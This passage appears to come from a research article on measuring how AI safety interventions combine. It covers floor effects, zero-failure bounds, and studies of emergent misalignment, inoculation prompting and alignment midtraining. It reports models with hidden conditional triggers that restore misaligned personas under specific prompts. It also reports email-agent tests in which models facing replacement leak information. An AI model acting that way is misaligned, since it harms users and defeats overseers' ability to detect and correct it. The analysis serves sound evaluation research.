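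To test additivity, the researchers predicted each cell's score from the others. A statistical model with separate effects for the AI model, skill and harness explained 73% of the variation on average, and one that also allowed pairwise interactions explained 81%. Some of that improvement could come from floor effects. In the main set of 512 cells, 16 scored below 2%, and 12 of those used the most basic harness. Rescaling each benchmark to run from 0 to 1 wouldn't correct for this, because the rescaling is linear.

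The clearest example comes from SQuAD, a test in which the answer is a short phrase in a supplied passage. With the basic harness, the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 10.7% without an added skill and 76.9% with an 18-word skill that asked for the shortest possible answer. A harness that standardised the answer format produced another reversal, raising the score without the skill to 36.6% but lowering the score with it to 55.0%.

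The official scoring rule, however, requires an exact match, so a full sentence containing the right phrase gets no credit. When Jin and colleagues gave credit to any response that contained a correct answer, the model scored 96.1% with neither the skill nor the better harness. The skill could therefore add almost nothing to the model's ability to find answers, and its 66-point gain came from formatting. This is consistent with the rule about reversals, because rescoring gives different marks to answers that the old rule marked as equally wrong, which no transform of the old scores can do.

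The same check showed that an apparent loss of ability was misleading. On a multi-step question-answering test, a skill optimised for Qwen3.5-9B cut the score of the much stronger GPT-5.6-sol from 62.0% to 13.6%. A correct answer still appeared in 74.1% of its responses, compared with 76.8% without the skill, but the skill had led the model to fill the answer field with a worksheet. The drop to 13.6% is a real failure for someone deploying the agent with a program that reads that field, but it does not show that the skill made the model worse at answering questions.

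## Combined safety interventions when failures are rare

A safety intervention that works leaves few failures, so a second one has little left to improve. Take the earlier example of two safety interventions, A and B, that each cut failures to a quarter, but with rates a tenth as high: 4% with neither, 1% with either one and 0.25% with both. The interaction contrast is +2.25 percentage points. It would be +2 if the pair removed every failure and +3 if B added nothing to A, so even a perfect result would look redundant when measured in percentage points. To find out whether B still works after A, the team has to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.25%.

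### Zero failures in 200 trials

A model with failure rate p gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1−p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound after a clean test is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model has no failures in 200 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1.5%. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 13% chance of passing all 200 trials, and one that fails 0.25% of the time has a 61% chance, so a test with no failures does little to distinguish them.

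The team needs about 1,700 trials per model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the two rates at the usual 5% significance level. It would then expect about 17 failures from one model and four from the other.

Testing for an interaction takes many more trials. The standard error of the logarithm of a low failure rate is roughly 1/√f, where f is the number of failures, so the estimate is least precise for the cell with both interventions, which has the fewest failures. Suppose B halves A's effect on the logarithm of the failure rate, so that the failure rate with both interventions is 0.5% instead of 0.25%. Detecting this interaction with 80% probability takes about 6,900 trials per cell.

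### What to do with a zero

Suppose a team runs 200 trials per cell and counts 20 failures with neither intervention, two with A, two with B and none with both. The zero leaves the contrast undefined in logarithms and logits. A common remedy is to add a small number to the failures and to the successes before taking logits. The result depends on the number:

| Added to failures and successes | Contrast in logits |
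|---|---|
| 1 in every cell | +0.93 |
| 0.5 in every cell | +0.58 |
| 0.5 in the cell with no failures only | +1.00 |
| 0.1 in every cell | −0.70 |
| 0.01 in every cell | −2.92 |

The same four counts can suggest either redundancy (a positive contrast) or strong synergy (a negative one).

One half is the best-justified constant to add to the counts of failures and successes. J. B. S. Haldane and Francis Anscombe showed in the 1950s that adding it removes most of the bias from an estimated logit. David Firth's penalised regression, which many analysts use for rare events, gives the same answer in a 2×2 table. But this justification fails when the expected number of failures is well below one. If the effects multiply in this example, the failure rate with both interventions is 0.1%, and 82% of tests with 200 trials will have no failures. The correction turns each of those results into a rate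 of about 0.25%, which makes the interventions look redundant. The estimate also depends on the size of the test, since 2,000 trials with no failures would give a rate of 0.025%.

Reporting a range avoids the correction. The pair's failure rate could be anything from 0 to 1.5%. With the other three cells held at their observed rates, the contrast in logarithms could be as high as +2.7 and has no lower limit. At +2.3, A would have no effect once B is in place, so the data are consistent with anything from complete redundancy to unlimited synergy. In percentage points, the contrast lies between +8 and +9.5, a narrow range that is little help in judging whether B still works after A.

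The team can also compare how likely the result is under each hypothesis. A test with no failures has an 82% chance if the effects multiply and a 13% chance if B adds nothing to A. This result is modest evidence for multiplication, favouring it by about six to one. A Bayesian analysis can combine such comparisons across many possible rates, but with so few failures the result will depend heavily on the prior, so the team should report results for more than one prior.

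### Inoculation prompting after alignment pretraining

Training a language model on narrowly harmful examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence of the same name, which changes the training prompts to request the unwanted behaviour explicitly. Training then puts less pressure on the model to adopt the behaviour by default. Alignment pretraining acts earlier, by changing the text about AI in the pretraining data.

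*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a 2026 study, tested inoculation prompts of three strengths on three base models with 6.9 billion parameters, two with alignment pretraining and one without. Strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3%. An equivalence test showed that the effect of inoculation with and without alignment pretraining differed by less than 3 percentage points at all three strengths. The researchers conclude that the interventions combine without measurable interference.

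The prediction being tested doesn't depend on the scale. Without inoculation, the three models had nearly the same rate, so alignment pretraining alone had little effect on this outcome. When an intervention has no effect alone, additivity on any scale predicts that it will have none in combination either. The study therefore tests whether alignment pretraining interferes with inoculation, but it can't show whether two protective effects add up.

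The equivalence margin depends on the scale. Three percentage points is more than 40% of inoculation's effect and at least ten times the failure rate that remains after inoculation. Two inoculated models that fail 3% and 0.25% of the time would count as equivalent by this standard, although one fails twelve times as often as the other.

The measured rates are much closer than that, but they rest on few failures. The reported 95% intervals for the inoculated models lie between 0.1% and 0.7%, which is about what three failures in 1,200 answers would give. If those are the counts, the contrast between two base models has a standard error of about 0.8 on the log scale. Inoculation cuts failures by a factor of roughly 28, and the data are compatible with alignment pretraining making that factor up to five times larger or smaller. The study supports the claim that there is no interference above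 3 points, but it can't rule out interference on a log or logit scale.

### Clean on standard questions

A low failure rate may also mean that the test lacks whatever triggers the behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, either mixed or one after the other. They asked standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck, with and without a system prompt that requests the answer as a Python string. The first row of this table comes from earlier work with slightly different coding cues.

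| Training | Misaligned, standard questions | Misaligned, with coding cues |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only | 20% | 65% |
| Mixture, 20% insecure code | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mixture, 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 benign conversations | 0.1% or less | 0.41% |

On standard questions, mixing in benign data and training on benign data afterwards look equally successful. With the coding prompt, the model trained on the 20% mixture fails more than 50 times as often as the one trained on benign data afterwards. The prompt alone doesn't cause misalignment, since GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers to it.

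A floor effect could explain some of this. If every model has a single tendency to misbehave, and coding cues raise it by a fixed number of logits, the first row implies an increase of 2.0. For the model with later benign training, we would expect a rate between 0.3% and 0.7% with coding cues, which fits the observed 0.41%. For the mixtures, we would expect at most 2.9%, far below the observed 22% to 25%. Some less standard curve could still reconcile the figures, because mixing lowers the rate both with and without coding cues, so its effect does not reverse.

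Dubiński and colleagues propose instead that fine-tuning produces both a general shift in behaviour and a habit tied to features of the training data. On this account, mixing removes the general shift but leaves much of the habit, so a single number cannot describe both effects.

Their clearest evidence for a second behaviour comes from a different experiment, in which they trained GPT-4.1 on answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, with an inoculation prompt about adopting an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. With inoculation, the rate was 1% or less in seven of ten training runs when the test had no system prompt, but restoring the inoculation prompt at test time raised the rate to nearly 100%. The same test prompts had no systematic effect on models trained without inoculation. Inoculation thus seems to lower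 the rate when the prompt is absent at test time and raise it when the prompt is present, which is a non-removable interaction. A test prompt telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in many cases.

Such triggers probably depend more on how the model represents the prompt than on what the prompt asks for. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts recover more of the suppressed behaviour when they produce activations closer to those of the inoculation context. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* shows that training with even an arbitrary fixed prompt can keep a trait from appearing when the prompt is absent, and that rephrasing the prompt during training reduces this effect. However, this can't fully explain inoculation, because in the study with alignment pretraining,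 prompts that asked for the bad trait protected better than placebo prompts, and some protection remained when the inoculation prompt was present at test time.

The harder condition can also reveal differences between versions of the same intervention. With the inoculation prompt restored, 21.6% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned after it was trained on another model's responses, compared with 11.6% after it was trained on its own. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4% in an earlier run without reasoning and 3.1% after training on full reasoning traces.

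A team can therefore test every cell in both conditions and compute a separate contrast for each condition. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) uses this design, with the training-time prompt absent in one condition and restored in the other. The team shouldn't assume that a harder condition raises the failure rate equally in every cell. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), adding instructions to every test prompt raised misalignment most in the untreated model and hardly at all after inoculation prompting. A team that doesn't know which of its training data were harmful is also unlikely to guess which cues to test.

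### Filtering and documents about well-behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report a full 2×2 table in which at least two cells have failure rates well above zero. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters, filtering out most discussion of AI from the training data, adding synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well, or doing both. Each test question offers a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. Some questions come from articles that also inspired the synthetic documents, and others come from a textbook that did not.

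With neither intervention, models chose the misaligned action 44.7% of the time on article questions and 39.6% on textbook questions. With filtering alone, those rates were 30.9% and 21.7%. The table shows the rates for the remaining conditions and the contrasts, separated by when the researchers added the documents.

| Documents added | Questions | Documents only | Both | Points | Logarithms | Logits |
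|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout training | Article | 9.2% | 4.2% | +8.8 | −0.42 | −0.25 |
| Throughout training | Textbook | 5.9% | 4.0% | +16.0 | +0.21 | +0.45 |
| Last 9% of training | Article | 6.0% | 2.3% | +10.1 | −0.59 | −0.41 |
| Last 9% of training | Textbook | 4.3% | 0.8% | +14.4 | −1.08 | −0.86 |
| Final 1% of training | Article | 0.9% | 2.8% | +15.7 | +1.50 | +1.75 |
| Final 1% of training | Textbook | 0.6% | 1.5% | +18.8 | +1.52 | +1.79 |

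Measured in percentage points, the interventions look redundant in every row, but no other result was possible. On article questions, for example, filtering alone removed 13.8 points, while the models with documents had at most 9.2 points left to lose. On the log and logit scales, the sign of the interaction varies.

Three rows show redundancy on all three scales. In the last two, filtering raises the failure rate, which would make the interaction non-removable. But the increases are only 1.9 and 0.9 percentage points, and each comes from comparing one training run with another. For documents added throughout training, variation between prompt formats alone gives the log-scale contrasts a standard error of roughly 0.3, so neither contrast is clearly different from zero.

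### Does later training preserve the gain?

Tice and colleagues also put their models through standard post-training and conclude that alignment pretraining complements it. This is true in the sense that a post-trained model does better with the documents than without them. With the system prompt "You are an AI assistant", the misalignment rate on article questions was 41.0% without the documents and 12.4% when they were added throughout pretraining.

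Before post-training, the rates were 44.7% and 9.2%. The contrast is +6.9 points, +0.39 in logarithms and +0.49 in logits, so the combination is less than additive on all three scales. Post-training lowered the rate for the model without the documents and raised it for the one with them, a reversal that no monotone transform removes. The increase was much larger, from 0.9% to 14.4%, when the documents came in the final 1% of training. The format of the questions also changed between the two stages, so post-training may not account for all of the increase. Tice and colleagues suggest that the safety data in their post-training dealt mainly with misuse, while their documents and questions dealt with risks such as deception and power-seeking.

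In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) similarly report that the advantage from training on documents about values disappeared after 5,000 samples of unrelated instruction tuning.

### Teaching the specification before the behaviour

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, make the strongest claim that training interventions complement each other. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, they train a model on documents that discuss its specification, the text describing how it should behave. They then fine-tune it on conversations that follow the specification. To test the model, they have it act as a company's email agent, let it discover that it may be replaced, and record harmful actions such as leaking information.

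The paper gives figures for three of the four conditions and shows the fourth, midtraining alone, on a chart. We can still work out how high the misalignment rate with midtraining alone must be for the two interventions together to reduce misalignment by more than the sum of their separate effects.

| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning only, with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
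| Both | 5% | 7% |
| Midtraining alone must exceed, in points | 25% | 47% |
| Midtraining alone must exceed, in logits | 11% | 35% |
| Midtraining alone must exceed, in logarithms | 7% | 27% |

For Qwen2.5, the claim of complementarity holds on all three scales if midtraining alone leaves more than 25% misalignment. This is plausible, since Li and colleagues write that neither stage alone comes close to the combined result. The requirement for Qwen3 is much stricter. Complementarity holds in percentage points only if midtraining alone reduces misalignment very little, from 54% to no lower than 47%. If the combined models learned from conversations without reasoning, they should be compared with models that had only fine-tuning without reasoning. Those models probably have a higher misalignment rate, which would lower all the thresholds.

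Li and colleagues also found that midtraining let Qwen2.5 reach similar misalignment rates with about 40 times less fine-tuning data. Comparing amounts of data, like compute-equivalent gain, doesn't depend on how the score is scaled, but it stops working near the floor. With enough reasoning data, Qwen3 reached almost zero misalignment with or without midtraining, and the researchers call for harder tests.

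In 2026, Google DeepMind tried a similar combination of midtraining and fine-tuning on Gemini 3 Flash. Midtraining improved results on most safety tests and often added to the gain from fine-tuning.

### OpenAI's follow-up

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) used the documents of Tice and colleagues to train a model similar to o4-mini. The researchers midtrained one copy on documents about aligned AI, another on documents about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding. OpenAI charts the scores without giving exact values, so we can't compute contrasts, but the directions of the differences are informative.

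On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three models finished in the expected order. Scores were much higher than in the original study and the gaps were smaller, which a ceiling could explain. OpenAI puts the original scores at about 60% aligned for models trained on misaligned documents and 75% for those trained on aligned ones, so the odds of an aligned answer doubled. If the better model scored 95%, the same doubling would be a gap of only 4.5 points.

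A ceiling effect doesn't explain the results on chat tests. Models trained on either kind of document scored at least as high as the model trained on neither, and on one benchmark the documents about misaligned AI worked better than those about aligned AI. The documents about misaligned AI lowered alignment on questions close to the training data and raised it elsewhere, so the tests can't all be measuring one tendency. OpenAI suggests that any document about alignment may make the subject more prominent to the model. On tests with agents, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

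The researchers left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so their experiment can't show whether such documents complement safety training. Testing that would require running all three models again with that stage included.
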